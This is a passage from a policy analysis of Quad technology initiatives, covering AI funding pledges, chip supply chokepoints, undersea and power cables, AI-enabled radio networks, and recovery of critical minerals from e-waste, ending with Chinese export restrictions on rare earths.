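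| Infrastructure fellowships | Each government, apparently | None | Not identified | More than 2,000 awarded |
| AI pledge | None named | None | Not identified | No projects announced under it |

The vaccine partnership had a manufacturer, a lender and a deadline, but it failed to meet its own goals. It depended on one factory, one main product and one country's willingness to export during an emergency. An AI scheme that relied on a single company's model would run a similar risk. The Palau project also had a single site, but PNCC could choose among several suppliers and had time to do so. Unlike the vaccine plan at its start, the Palau project had a customer that wanted the network and would have to run it afterwards.

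The fellowships show that the Quad can meet a target without naming one organisation to run the programme. Each government can train people in its own way and report a number. Dollar amounts of AI assistance are just as easy to add up, so the four governments will quite possibly announce that they have passed $85 million. The past four pledges give much less reason to expect $85 million of projects that would not otherwise have happened.

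Of the AI plans, the American offer to Malaysia most resembles the Palau project, because it involves one country, one system and a government that is already putting in its own money. If the offer counts towards the pledge, that part of the money could have a fairly good chance of arriving. For the rest, the best early sign would be a notice that lists a grant, a recipient and a closing date for bids. USTDA published one for Palau in the summer of 2023, within three months of the Quad's announcement.

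## Mapping weak points in chip supply and building trusted networks

Besides the AI pledge, the ministers in Atlanta announced plans for the hardware and networks that AI runs on. EconoTimes' *Quad Plans to Map Chip and AI Hardware Supply Risks* (2026) reported that they would map chokepoints in the supply of advanced chips and AI hardware before disruptions occur. A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that losing one would stop or slow the whole chain. The ministers didn't publish a method, so the best guide to the plan is how governments usually map chokepoints.

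### How to map a supply chain

Officials first list the stages. For an AI chip, the main ones are

- design, by companies such as Nvidia, using specialised software that comes mostly from three suppliers;
- materials, including silicon wafers, gases and light-sensitive chemicals;
- machines that print, etch and inspect the circuits;
- manufacture of the processor;
- manufacture of the memory that feeds it data;
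- packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one unit.

Next, officials measure how concentrated each stage is. A common measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares in percent. Ten equal suppliers give an index of 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a monopoly gives 100² = 10,000. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The index can understate the risk if officials count only companies, because five competitors in one earthquake zone may all stop production on the same day.

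The third step is to estimate how long it would take to replace a lost supplier, including the time to build a plant, equip it and get customers to approve its products. Officials can then rank the risks, for example by multiplying the yearly chance of a disruption by the share of output lost and the years needed to replace the supplier.

The hardest part of mapping weak points is getting the information. Companies know their own suppliers but often not their suppliers' suppliers. The Japanese food company Ajinomoto, best known for MSG, makes nearly all of the insulating film used in packaging high-performance processors, which few people would guess from a list of chip companies. Firms also guard their customer lists. When the US Commerce Department surveyed the industry during the chip shortage of 2021, some large manufacturers withheld details about individual customers. The department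 still learned that buyers' typical stocks of certain chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five.

Knowing about a chokepoint early can help chipmakers withstand a disruption. Two Ukrainian companies made about half of the world's chip-grade neon, a gas used in the lasers that print circuits, until Russia's invasion halted their production in March 2022. Chip production continued. Neon prices had soared after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, which led manufacturers to build up stocks, recycle the gas and look for other suppliers.

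### Three chokepoints in AI hardware

Leading-edge manufacture, the lithography machines it needs and high-bandwidth memory are all well-known chokepoints. The shares below are rounded and reflect the market in about 2025:

| Stage | Main suppliers | Concentration index | Time to replace the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge processors | TSMC (Taiwan), about 90% | about 8,200 | at least 3.5 years |
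| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | 10,000 | probably more than a decade |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea), 60%; Samsung (South Korea) and Micron (United States), 20% each | 4,400 | 2 to 3 years |

TSMC makes chips that other companies design. Its first plant in Arizona took about three and a half years from groundbreaking to production, even with TSMC's own engineers and manufacturing processes. Replacing its many plants in Taiwan would take much longer. China claims the island, and earthquakes there have repeatedly interrupted production.

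Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines use very short-wavelength light to print the finest circuits. ASML sold fewer than 50 of them in 2025, at roughly $200 million or more each. The company took about two decades to turn the idea into a machine fit for mass production, using mirrors from Germany and light sources from California.

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor. Without it, a fast AI chip would spend much of its time waiting for data. A new supplier needs both a factory and a customer's approval. Samsung announced one version in February 2024, but news outlets did not report Nvidia's approval of it until September 2025.

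Lithography is the most concentrated part of the chip supply chain. If ASML stopped deliveries, chipmakers could keep using their existing machines for as long as they could get parts and repairs, so the main early effect would be to limit expansion. But a shutdown of TSMC's plants in Taiwan would cut off most of the supply of new AI processors.

To illustrate, if TSMC and SK Hynix each had a 1 percent chance per year of losing all production, the expected loss would be about 11 days of world output per year for TSMC (0.01 × 0.9 × 3.5 years) and about five days for SK Hynix (0.01 × 0.6 × 2.5 years). If the chance for TSMC were 3 percent, its figure would triple to about 34 days. Analysts can count factories fairly well, but the ranking depends heavily on the chance of a war or blockade, which nobody knows.

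The same mapping would reveal a less obvious weak point in packaging. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins processors to high-bandwidth memory, and it had to send its early Arizona processors to Taiwan for this step. A map showing only where processors were made would overstate how much the Arizona plant had reduced the risk.

### The 2021 semiconductor initiative

The Quad has made a similar effort before. In September 2021, at their first in-person summit, its leaders launched a Semiconductor Supply Chain Initiative to map capacity, identify vulnerabilities and make the supply of chips and their components more secure. In May 2022 they said they had mapped the Quad's capacity and vulnerabilities, and they issued principles for technology supply chains.

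The Quad governments published no map of weak points that outsiders could check. This doesn't prove the work was poor, since a detailed list would also help anyone who wanted to exploit those weak points, and companies are more willing to share secrets with officials who keep them. But without a public map, it is difficult to connect any later investment to the initiative.

The 2021 initiative's visible results were mostly arrangements for cooperation, and no chip factory is clearly a product of it. By the Wilmington summit in 2024, the four governments had agreed a memorandum for a "contingency network", meant to help them cooperate on risks to chip supply. The leaders also welcomed the Quad Investors Network, a private group that they said "facilitates investments in strategic technologies", including semiconductors (The Quantum Insider, *Australia, India, Japan and U.S. Announce Continued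 Support for Quad Investors Network*, 2024).

日本時事新聞 describes the Atlanta mapping as a new effort. Starting again may be justified, since the first map predates ChatGPT and demand for high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging has since grown enormously. The ministers also included AI hardware this time, which could extend to servers, networking and power equipment. They would have made a stronger case by explaining what happened to the first map and the contingency network, and how the new work relates to Pax Silica's.

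### What each Quad member contributes

None of the three largest suppliers in the table is from a Quad country, but all depend on Quad companies. The United States leads in chip design and design software, makes many of the machines that etch and inspect chips, and has the only large Quad memory manufacturer that makes high-bandwidth memory. It also hosts new leading-edge chip plants.

Japan is strongest in materials and equipment. Two Japanese companies make about half the world's silicon wafers, and Japanese firms supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals for extreme ultraviolet lithography. Japan's government is also backing Rapidus, a company that aims to mass-produce leading-edge chips in Hokkaido from 2027.

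India mainly contributes chip design engineers. Its government estimates that about a fifth of the world's total work there, many for foreign companies. Micron assembles and tests memory chips in Gujarat, where the Indian conglomerate Tata is building a plant with a Taiwanese partner. That plant will make older types of chip, which are needed for cars and appliances but can't replace TSMC's AI processors. Australia has research strengths and minerals but no large commercial chip factory.

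These strengths fit together well on paper, but mapping the supply chain doesn't add capacity. Somebody has to pay for a factory, train its staff and find customers who will keep buying after the emergency has passed. Chipmakers usually build where costs are lowest, so governments that want a second source elsewhere often have to subsidise it. In 2022 the US Congress approved about $39 billion in incentives for chip manufacturing, and TSMC's award for Arizona was $6.6 billion.

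In a more recent example, involving memory chips, Nikkei reported in November 2025 that Micron would spend 1.5 trillion yen (about $9.6 billion) on a high-bandwidth memory plant in Hiroshima, with up to a third of the money coming from Japan's government. The plant was expected to start shipping around 2028. Quad members might use their map to recommend this kind of project, in which an American company makes scarce memory in Japan, but starting this one took a company's investment plan and a large subsidy.

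A cheaper use of the map would be to plan for shortages. The four governments could agree which spare parts to stockpile, warn one another when a supplier is in trouble, or speed up permits for a substitute. These steps could keep a major plant from closing because it lost its supply of one minor chemical, though they would not replace TSMC.

### Why AI access depends on networks

Most people use AI that runs in a distant data centre, so their questions and the answers travel over a network. Text needs very little capacity. A 500-word answer takes up about 3 kilobytes, while a minute of high-definition video at 5 megabits per second takes up 37.5 megabytes, as much as 12,500 such answers. A slow connection is good enough for a basic chatbot if it is reliable and affordable, but voice, images, video and large company records need more capacity.

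Unreliable connections can be a serious problem for small islands. A volcanic eruption in January 2022 cut Tonga's only international cable, and the repair took about five weeks. Satellites restored some service in the meantime, but a hospital that relied on a foreign cloud for AI would have had trouble using it.

Cable connections also affect where companies build data centres. Customers won't accept a site that one damaged cable can cut off, so a second cable can help a country attract data centres as well as reach those elsewhere.

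### Priority countries for 5G and 6G

The ministers said they would identify priority countries for cooperation on 5G, 6G, Open RAN (the approach behind the Palau project) and AI-enabled radio networks, but they had named none by the end of the Atlanta meeting. Jha adds that they want to develop a pipeline of trusted 5G projects. In development finance, a pipeline is a list of projects at different stages of preparation, from an early study to a signed loan.

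Timing probably matters more than need in choosing where to build trusted networks. An operator that bought a network last year won't want another for a long time, whatever the Quad offers. A country whose operators are about to replace old equipment is a much better prospect, especially if a Chinese supplier is offering cheap credit. The Marshall Islands, where the United States is already funding a network study, would be an obvious candidate.

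Buyers of Open RAN have reason to ask about security, since more suppliers and interfaces mean more places for mistakes. The Quad examined these risks in its 2023 Open RAN Security Report, one of the earlier projects listed in *Critical and emerging technology*, from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The report found that most of the threats also apply to conventional networks. That is reassuring about the design, but small operators are still short of engineers.

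Engineers are still writing the 6G standards, and the industry expects the first commercial services around 2030. For now, cooperation on 6G mostly means research and joint positions in standards bodies. The communications standards project that the ministers planned in May is to focus mainly on 6G, according to the Quad factsheet. In August, Lee (2026) reported in *US rallies 24 nations to compete for 6G* that the United States is also recruiting a larger group. A small country can join such a group cheaply, but a good 4G network will benefit it sooner.

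### AI in radio networks

An AI-enabled radio access network, or AI-RAN, uses AI in the part of a mobile network that connects phones to masts. The AI-RAN Alliance, an industry group formed in 2024, distinguishes three uses:

- **AI for RAN** improves the network itself. Radio signals bounce off buildings and fade as people move, and a trained model can estimate the distortion and correct for it. Other models predict quiet periods, so that the operator can switch off some radios and save electricity.
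- **AI and RAN** means running both on the same computers. At night, when few people are making calls, the operator could use the spare capacity for AI work or rent it out.
- **AI on RAN** offers AI services from computers near the mast. A camera that watches for accidents at a port could get an answer without sending its video to another country.

The first use has the best evidence. The Japanese operator SoftBank reported in 2025 that a model of this kind raised upload speeds by about 30 percent in its tests. Results will vary in ordinary networks, and the extra computing uses power.

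The business case for the other two is less certain. Blackman (2026), in *AI-RAN Alliance moves to implementation blueprints and edge business models*, reported in October that the alliance was still working out where to run the AI, how to share the infrastructure and how to make money from the service. Spare capacity at a mast has value only if a nearby customer wants it. A city like Manila may have such customers, but on an outer island of Fiji a powerful AI chip would probably sit idle most of the time.

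AI-RAN could also limit the choice of suppliers that Open RAN is meant to widen. Many AI-RAN designs rely on Nvidia processors, and Nvidia agreed in October 2025 to invest $1 billion in Nokia to develop such networks. An operator that adopted one could have more radios to choose from but fewer chips. Its base stations would also depend on TSMC's leading-edge plants, the biggest chokepoint in the chip supply chain. The Quad could reduce these risks by funding only systems that work with several makers' processors and keep carrying calls if the AI fails.

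### Digital identity standards

A digital identity lets people prove who they are online, for example when they open a bank account or apply for a benefit. India's Aadhaar system covers well over a billion people and can check fingerprints, Japan issues My Number cards with a chip, and Australia has a voluntary national scheme. The United States has no single national system.

The Quad plans to map the standards, a much more modest step than linking the databases. A workshop that its ministers planned in May is meant to produce a technical "translation guide", and in Atlanta they said the mapping would continue. American guidelines, for instance, have three levels of confidence in a person's identity, depending on the evidence the person has shown, while Australia uses a different scale. An Australian bank could use the guide to find which Australian level comes closest to American level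 2 and what evidence is missing.

The bank would still decide whether to accept the American identity, and the law might not let it. Mutual recognition would need agreements on liability, privacy and what happens when an identity turns out to be false. Critics of Aadhaar have documented cases where failed fingerprint checks kept poor people from getting food rations, so any country that copies such a system needs a way for people to get help when it fails.

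The link between identity and AI access is fairly weak. A person can ask a chatbot about farming without proving who they are. Identity matters more when an AI agent files a tax return or moves money for somebody, because the tax office or bank has to know whom the agent represents and what it may do.

### The undersea cable partnership

The cable plans are further along than the other network plans. Undersea cables carry nearly all data between continents, and the Quad launched its Partnership for Cable Connectivity and Resilience in May 2023. Under it, an Australian centre advises governments on cable policy and regulation, the United States trains officials and companies, and India has studied how to expand repair services in the region. Australia, Japan and the United States have also paid for cables. By September 2024, the Quad members had committed over $140 million to cables in the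 Pacific.

One of these is the East Micronesia Cable, about 2,250 kilometres long, which Australia, Japan and the United States funded to connect Nauru, Kiribati's main atoll and the Micronesian island of Kosrae. Its history shows that preferring trusted suppliers can make a project more expensive and delay it. An earlier version, backed by development banks and priced at about $73 million, collapsed in 2021 after the United States objected to a low bid from a Chinese company formerly owned by Huawei. The three donors and the island governments signed a contract with Japan's NEC in 2023, for a project costing about $95 million. Inflation and design changes may explain some of the increase. The islands also waited two years longer for a contract.

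The Quad's main target has slipped a little. In 2024 the leaders expected all Pacific island countries to have a primary cable connection by the end of 2025. By May 2026 the Quad ministers described support "to ensure" that all members of the Pacific Islands Forum, the region's main political body, were connected "by 2026". In Manila the leaders said they were proud of the partnership's progress but did not say whether every country was now connected.

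A first cable makes the biggest difference to speed and price, and a second protects against a break like Tonga's. In Atlanta, the ministers discussed fast routes with alternative connections and sharing ways to keep cables secure. The leaders later welcomed new cables in the Indian Ocean but did not name routes or costs. The Hindi newspaper Jagran reports that India will play a large part in laying them.

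According to the text published by the Prime Minister of Australia, the leaders also announced that Australia would expand its part of the partnership to electricity cables. They did not announce a budget or name a project. Singapore is a likely user of such cables, since it has little room for solar farms and hopes to import about 6 gigawatts of low-carbon electricity by 2035. One company wants to supply some of it from northern Australia through a cable more than 4,000 kilometres long. Imported power could supply Singapore's data centres.

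Electricity cables cost far more than data cables. The East Micronesia Cable, which carries data, cost about $42,000 per kilometre. Viking Link, a 765-kilometre power link between Britain and Denmark, cost about £1.7 billion including its converter stations. That is roughly $2.8 million per kilometre, more than 60 times as much. Australia can therefore do more by advising on routes, permits and repairs than by paying for construction. For remote Pacific islands, solar panels and batteries will probably be much cheaper than a cable, so the new work is likely to help Southeast Asia most.

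## Recovering critical minerals from electronic waste

Critical minerals are those that governments consider economically essential and at risk of supply disruption. Chips, hard drives and phone masts contain them. China refines most of the world's supply of many of them and has limited exports of several, so the Quad countries want other sources. One possible source is discarded electrical and electronic equipment, known as e-waste. In Atlanta, the ministers welcomed an American commitment of $10 million to recover minerals from waste, under an initiative launched sixteen months earlier.

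### The 2025 initiative and its $20 billion aim

The Quad ministers launched the Quad Critical Minerals Initiative in Washington on 1 July 2025. The Quad factsheet called it a "new flagship initiative" and made recovering minerals from e-waste one of its priorities, but gave no budget. According to the International Energy Agency's summary, *Quad Critical Minerals Initiative*, the ministers feared that relying on one country for refining could expose their industries to coercion, price manipulation and shortages.

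Ten months later, in the Australian Foreign Minister's *Quad critical minerals initiative Framework* (2026), published on 26 May, the four governments said they intended to "mobilize up to $20 billion in government and private sector support" for mining, processing and recycling "through new and existing efforts".

This wording is even looser than that of the AI pledge, which set a minimum. "Support" includes grants, loans, guarantees, insurance and agreements to buy a mine's output. A project can qualify if it is in a Quad country, is run by a Quad company or supplies a Quad market, so an American company's mine in Argentina could count.

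The biggest problem with the $20 billion figure is that it may include existing support. The National's *Quad members unveil 20bn critical minerals initiative* (2026) reports that the US Export-Import Bank had already put $10 billion into Project Vault, a planned mineral stockpile. The US government also says it has supported minerals projects with more than $30 billion, but that total includes letters of interest, which say a lender may consider a loan and commit it to very little. If all of this counts, the United States had passed $20 billion on its own before the four countries announced the initiative.

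The framework lists no projects, sets no deadline and specifies no national shares. An Indian commentary summarised in IANS's *Why Quad must back India in setting up industrial base* (2026) criticised the framework for reserving nothing for processing plants in India, because the country could end up buying Australian ore while still importing the valuable refined materials. At the Manila summit, Trump said the four countries had signed several agreements on minerals, but *Quad’s big critical minerals push* (Hilotin, 2026) reported no sums for them.

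Some joint projects exist. The United States Studies Centre's *Operationalising the Quad Critical Minerals Initiative* (2026) describes a plan by Australia, Japan and the United States to recover gallium (a metal used in some chips) in Australia and sell it to Japan. That partnership doesn't depend on the $20 billion aim, though, and it is hard to identify any funding that does.

### What the United States offered in Atlanta

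The purpose of the $10 million is much clearer. Jha reports that it is meant to "promote" recycling plants and related infrastructure in India and the ASEAN countries. The ministers also welcomed private investment in collection networks, processing plants and refineries. "Promote" could mean funding feasibility studies or equipment such as furnaces, and Jha's account doesn't list any plants.

In 2025, before the pledge, the US State Department and Japan's environment ministry brought recyclers, metal refiners, manufacturers and investors together in Osaka to look for e-waste business in the ASEAN region, according to the ministry's *U.S.-Japan Critical Minerals ASEAN Supply Chain Seminar* (2025). The American money might go to projects that came out of such talks.

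In November 2026, an Indian government board agreed to lend 100 million rupees, a little over $1 million, to the Hyderabad company NeoSeekermetals (IANS, *TDB, NeoSeekermetals join hands to scale critical minerals recovery from e-waste*, 2026). The loan covers half the cost of taking the company's process for e-waste and lithium-ion batteries from the test stage to commercial use. At that price, $10 million would pay for four or five such projects outright, or half the cost of about nine.

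The money for India and the whole of ASEAN would not go far on a large plant. In August the United States awarded $500 million to seven domestic projects, including battery recycling and cobalt refining (Gonzalez, 2026, *US awards $500m to seven critical minerals and battery projects*). Those projects received an average of about $71 million each, seven times the amount for India and ASEAN combined.

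### From a discarded device to pure metal

Recovery usually has five steps:

1. **Collection.** A shop, a city or a scrap dealer gathers old devices. Many never get this far, because people keep them in drawers or throw them out with the rubbish.
2. **Dismantling.** Workers remove batteries, which can catch fire, and take out valuable parts such as circuit boards.
3. **Shredding and sorting.** Machines break up the rest. Magnets pull out the steel, electric currents in a spinning drum throw out the aluminium, and other machines separate plastics and copper by density or colour.
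4. **Heat or chemical treatment.** A smelter melts the metal-rich pieces, or a chemical plant dissolves them in acid or another solution.
5. **Refining.** The plant separates the metals from one another and purifies them until a manufacturer will buy them.

Losses multiply across collection, dismantling and extraction. If collectors get half of all devices, dismantlers remove 70 percent of the useful parts from those, and the plant extracts 90 percent of the metal, the overall yield is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 31 percent. Better collection would increase that yield much more than a better chemical process. Raising the collection rate from 50 to 80 percent would add nineteen percentage points, while raising the plant's yield from 90 to 99 percent would add only three.

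### Why recyclers recover gold but lose rare earths

A tonne of computer circuit boards contains roughly 200 grams of gold, while many gold mines get less than 5 grams from a tonne of rock. At $4,000 an ounce, the gold in the boards is worth about $25,700. The boards also contain perhaps 200 kilograms of copper, which helps refiners extract the gold. In a copper smelter, the gold dissolves into the molten copper. The refiner then purifies the copper by passing a current through it, and the gold collects in a sludge at the bottom of the tank.

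The strongest permanent magnets require neodymium and praseodymium, and sometimes dysprosium and terbium, which all belong to a group of seventeen metals called rare earths. These metals react so readily with oxygen that in a smelter they end up in the slag, the glassy waste that floats on the molten metal, where they are too dilute to be worth extracting. To recover them, a recycler has to remove the magnets before smelting, which requires an additional process and another buyer.

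Gallium is even harder to recover because a phone contains only a tiny amount, spread over a few small chips. Chipmakers recycle the gallium in their own production waste, where it is fairly concentrated, but hardly anyone recovers it from old devices.

The $10 million could end up funding a plant that recovers copper and some profitable gold but loses all the neodymium in the slag. Such a plant could still qualify as a critical minerals facility, because the United States added copper to its official list of critical minerals in 2025 and India's list also includes it. If the aim is to reduce dependence on China, the American officials distributing the money should specify which minerals they want recovered.

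### A tonne of hard drives

Hard drives are one of the better sources of rare earths because they contain strong rare-earth magnets that help move the arm that reads the disk. Drives vary, but reasonable round numbers for a desktop model are a total weight of 600 grams and 12 grams of magnets, with neodymium and praseodymium making up 30 percent of the magnets' weight.

| Step | Result for one tonne of drives |
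|---|---|
| Number of drives | 1,667 |
| Magnets | 20 kg |
| Rare earths in the magnets | 6 kg |
| Rare earths recovered at 90% yield | 5.4 kg |
| Weight when sold as oxide | 6.3 kg |
| Value at $110 per kg of oxide | about $690 |

The $110 is the minimum price the US Defense Department guaranteed to the American producer MP Materials in July 2025, when the market price was slightly more than half that. At $60 a kilogram, the same oxide would sell for about $380.

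Labour could use up most of this. If a worker needs two minutes to remove the magnets from a drive, the tonne takes 56 hours. Even at the guaranteed price, that leaves about $12 per hour of work to cover wages, transport, chemicals, energy and profit. The work might be profitable in India, especially if the same worker also sells the aluminium and circuit boards, but it is unlikely to be in Japan or Australia unless a machine does it. The United States Studies Centre also warned that recycling needs a lot of labour and energy, and that the Quad countries would have to cooperate to make it competitive.

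Many owners also insist on shredding drives to destroy the data, which shatters the brittle magnets and leaves the pieces stuck to bits of steel. But in 2025 Western Digital, Microsoft and two recycling companies said they had recovered about 90 percent of the rare earths from some 22 tonnes of shredded drives and related parts, using a copper salt solution instead of acid. On the assumptions above, 22 tonnes would contain only about 130 kilograms of rare earths, so this was more a successful trial than a new source of supply.

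### How much e-waste there is

*The Global E-waste Monitor 2024*, a United Nations report by Cornelis Baldé and colleagues, estimates that the world produced about 62 million tonnes of e-waste in 2022. Governments could document proper collection and recycling for only 22.3 percent of it, and for about 12 percent of Asia's. The report projects that the total will reach 82 million tonnes by 2030 and the documented share will fall to 20 percent, because people are buying electronics faster than countries are building collection systems.

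The UN estimates India's e-waste at 4.1 million tonnes. The Indian government's estimate for the 2023–24 financial year was only 1.75 million tonnes, partly because it is based on sales of listed types of equipment. The government reported that about 43 percent of its total went through registered recyclers. That tonnage is only about 18 percent of the UN figure.

Most of the rest goes to informal recyclers. Dealers go door to door and pay households for old appliances, which makes them very good at collection. They sell the devices to small workshops that repair what they can and break up the remainder, often by burning the plastic off cables or dissolving circuit boards in open tubs of acid. Mathias Schluep and colleagues reported in *Recycling – From E-waste to Resources* (2009) that such workshops recovered only about a quarter of the gold in circuit boards, compared with 95 percent at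 a modern smelter.

The smoke and dust can contain lead, mercury and dioxins. The best-known evidence of harm comes from Guiyu, a Chinese town that was once a centre of informal recycling. *Elevated Blood Lead Levels of Children in Guiyu, an Electronic Waste Recycling Town in China* (2007), by Xia Huo and colleagues, reports that young children there averaged 15.3 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, compared with 9.9 in a nearby town without the industry. Lead can permanently impair a child's learning, and doctors know of no safe level. Other differences between the towns could explain some of the gap, and the nearby town's average was also high, so it was not a clean baseline.

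A new plant that tries to replace the dealers will probably run short of waste, because the dealers pay cash and have lower costs. Paying them to deliver whole circuit boards and magnets would use their skill at collection and keep the dangerous chemistry out of people's homes. A $10 million programme could fund trials of this in several cities.

### India's recycling incentives

India already spends far more on this than the United States has offered. Its National Critical Mineral Mission has a budget of 163 billion rupees (roughly $1.8 billion) for the seven financial years to 2030–31, according to IANS. Under the mission, the cabinet approved a 15 billion rupee recycling scheme in September 2025, then worth about $170 million. The government pays 20 percent of the cost of equipment for plants that start production on time, and gives them a further subsidy as their sales grow. It set aside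 a third of the money for small and new recyclers. A company has to extract the minerals to qualify, so it can't just shred batteries and export the powder.

The government expects the scheme to create capacity for 270,000 tonnes of waste a year and to yield about 40,000 tonnes of critical minerals, or 15 percent of the waste by weight. The tonne of hard drives yielded about half a percent of its weight in rare earths, so most of the 40,000 tonnes will presumably be battery materials such as nickel, cobalt and lithium, which are useful but won't replace Chinese magnets.

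A separate set of rules, in force since April 2023, makes electronics producers responsible for recycling. Each producer has an annual target, based on its past sales, which rises to 80 percent from 2027–28. Producers meet their targets by buying certificates from registered recyclers. Initially, recyclers could earn certificates only for gold, copper, aluminium and iron, so a producer could meet its whole target without paying anyone to recover rare earths. Several manufacturers, including Samsung and LG, have also gone to court over the government's minimum price for recycling. Adding magnet metals to India's certificate system might increase their recovery more than subsidising another plant would.

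### Why e-waste needs permission to cross a border

Few countries have enough waste, or the right plants, to do every step at home, so circuit boards from Manila might go to a copper smelter in Japan. The Basel Convention, a 1989 treaty on trade in hazardous waste, governs such shipments. Since 1 January 2025, it has required prior informed consent for all e-waste, including the non-hazardous kind that members could previously trade fairly freely.

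For the boards from Manila, the Philippine authorities would first notify Japan and any country on the route. Japan could agree, refuse, set conditions or ask for more information. The exporter also needs a contract that provides for safe treatment, and the boards can't leave until Japan has agreed in writing. This can take months, and in that time the exporter has to pay for storage and the price of copper may fall.

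The United States signed the Basel Convention in 1990 but never ratified it, so members may trade covered waste with it only under a separate agreement with suitable environmental standards. An arrangement within the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, covers the United States, Japan and Australia, although its members couldn't agree on a common rule for non-hazardous e-waste. Malaysia and the Philippines have older agreements that let them send hazardous waste to the United States but not receive it from there. India doesn't belong to the OECD, so an Indian recycler can't simply ship e-waste to an American refinery.

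The ministers planned in their May framework to explore simpler procedures "among Quad partners", in line with each country's laws and international obligations. Jha reports that in Atlanta they paired this with stronger enforcement of existing rules. The two aims are compatible. The convention already allows an exporter to use one notification to cover up to a year of regular shipments of the same waste to the same plant. Governments could make more use of this, move the paperwork online and agree in advance which plants are safe. India and the United States would also need a bilateral agreement.

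Exporters can also avoid the delay by processing more of the waste before shipping it. Clean metal scrap, including rare earth metal, generally doesn't need consent under the convention. A plant in Vietnam that removes magnets from old drives and sorts them properly may be able to export them much more easily than whole drives. This is a good reason to put American money into facilities near the waste.

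The main objection to easier trade is that waste brokers would abuse it. *Brokers of Shame* (2025), a report by the Basel Action Network, an American group that campaigns against waste dumping, estimated that about 2,000 containers of e-waste leave the United States every month, mostly for Asia and often under false descriptions. The group has reason to look for the worst cases, but governments in the region share its concern. Thailand banned imports of most e-waste in 2020, and Malaysia announced a complete ban in February 2026. A Quad plan that looked like a way to reopen their ports to e-waste would lose support in the countries meant to host the plants.

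### How much demand recycling could meet

Recycled e-waste now meets about 1 percent of demand for rare earths, according to Baldé and colleagues. Recycling hard drives alone won't raise that share much. Manufacturers shipped roughly 120 million drives in 2024. On the assumptions above, recycling every one of them at the end of its life would yield around 390 tonnes of rare earths, less than half a percent of the roughly 90,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths the world uses each year.

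Electric cars and wind turbines contain far more, but they will stay in use for many years. Meanwhile demand grows. The share of future demand that recycling can meet is roughly the recovery rate divided by the growth in demand over the product's life. With demand growing by 5 percent a year, an assumption for illustration, the results are:

| Product life | Share met at 31% recovery | Share met at 81% recovery |
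|---|---|---|
| 5 years, such as some electronics | 25% | 64% |
| 15 years, such as a car | 15% | 39% |
| 25 years, such as a wind turbine | 9% | 24% |

The 31 percent is the yield from the earlier example. Reaching 81 percent would require collecting nine in ten devices and losing only 5 percent at each later step. No country comes close to that for small electronics. Cars are more promising because owners rarely store one they no longer use, but a car sold in 2026 may not reach a scrapyard until after 2040.

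Forecasts for battery metals and copper are more favorable, but the gains would take just as long to arrive. In *Recycling of Critical Minerals* (2024), the International Energy Agency estimated that by 2050, more recycling could reduce the need for new mine supply by about 40 percent for copper and cobalt and about 25 percent for lithium and nickel. This assumes governments meet their climate pledges and collect far more old batteries than they do now.

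Factory waste is available sooner. Cutting and grinding can turn a fifth or more of a magnet block into scrap, which is clean, already in one place and of known composition. Japan, the Quad's main magnet maker, has long recycled this scrap. The amount of scrap depends on how many magnets a country makes, so recycling it helps Japan now and will help India only as its magnet industry grows.

The experts convened by the United States Studies Centre and the State Department discussed recycling as one of the low-cost measures that could bring early results. Their final report is due in January 2027. For rare earths, early results are most likely where many identical devices are retired at the same time. Data centre operators replace drives by the thousand, know exactly what the drives contain and can send them directly to a recycler. Johor, in southern Malaysia, has one of the largest data centre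 clusters in Southeast Asia. A recycling plant there could start with local drives, without an exemption from Malaysia's import ban.

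## Chinese and American export restrictions

China's hold on mineral refining was one reason the ministers wanted to recover minerals from scrap. They were probably also thinking of it when they "expressed grave concerns regarding economic coercion, including through arbitrary export restrictions", the sharpest words in the Atlanta press release. They also complained about "non-market policies and practices that result in overcapacity", but did not name a country in either complaint.

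Export restrictions are bans, caps, taxes or licence requirements on goods or technology leaving a country. All four Quad governments use them in some form, so they can hardly object to them in general. Their complaint depends on which restrictions count as "arbitrary", a term they didn't define.

### Why reporters thought of China

When Reuters asked Rubio whether the criticism was aimed at China, he said the Quad was not "an anti-China or anti-anybody coalition" but that the behaviour was "coming repetitively from one country", according to *Quad's economic coercion claims slammed for double standards* (Deng and Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

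China fits that description better than any other country. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths and was in an open dispute with Japan over mineral exports. Shalal adds that the United States was assembling a coalition of G20 countries worried about China's dominance in minerals. In June, Rubio had told Congress that such worries were central to virtually every major American diplomatic engagement (IANS, *China competition now drives nearly every US diplomatic conversation, says Rubio*, 2026). The Indian journalist Jacob also took the text to refer to China, and noted that the ministers' call to rely less on single suppliers did too (*Quad sharpens economic, maritime strategy amid growing concerns over China's influence*, 2026).

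India and Australia also have grievances about trade with China. Chinese curbs on magnets disrupted Indian carmakers in 2025, and shipments of Chinese specialty fertiliser to India stalled that year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Quad calls out export curbs, Strait of Hormuz closure* (2026). In 2020, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, China put heavy duties on Australian barley and wine and stopped buying most of its coal. It had lifted these measures by 2024.

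The ministers had practical reasons not to name China. *Quad not 'anti-China', says Rubio* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen soon after the Quad leaders' summit. China also remains Australia's largest export market. But because the ministers' complaint names no country, it can also apply to the United States.

### The 2010 halt and the 2014 ruling

In September 2010, a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Japan detained the captain. About two weeks later, traders began reporting that Chinese customs officers were holding back rare earths bound for Japan, and shipments didn't return to normal until late November.

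Beijing denied imposing an embargo and never published an order for one. *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?* (2013), by Amy King and Shiro Armstrong, examined Japanese import data port by port and found no uniform drop after the collision. China had also cut its worldwide export quota by about 40 percent in July, before the collision, so Japanese buyers would have faced shortages anyway.

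Japan acted as though the embargo was real. In 2011 a Japanese state agency and a trading house invested $250 million in the Australian rare-earth company Lynas, and over the following decade China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent. The price of neodymium rose more than tenfold between early 2010 and the summer of 2011. It then collapsed as buyers used less and new supply arrived, and in 2015 the owner of the only American rare-earth mine went bankrupt.

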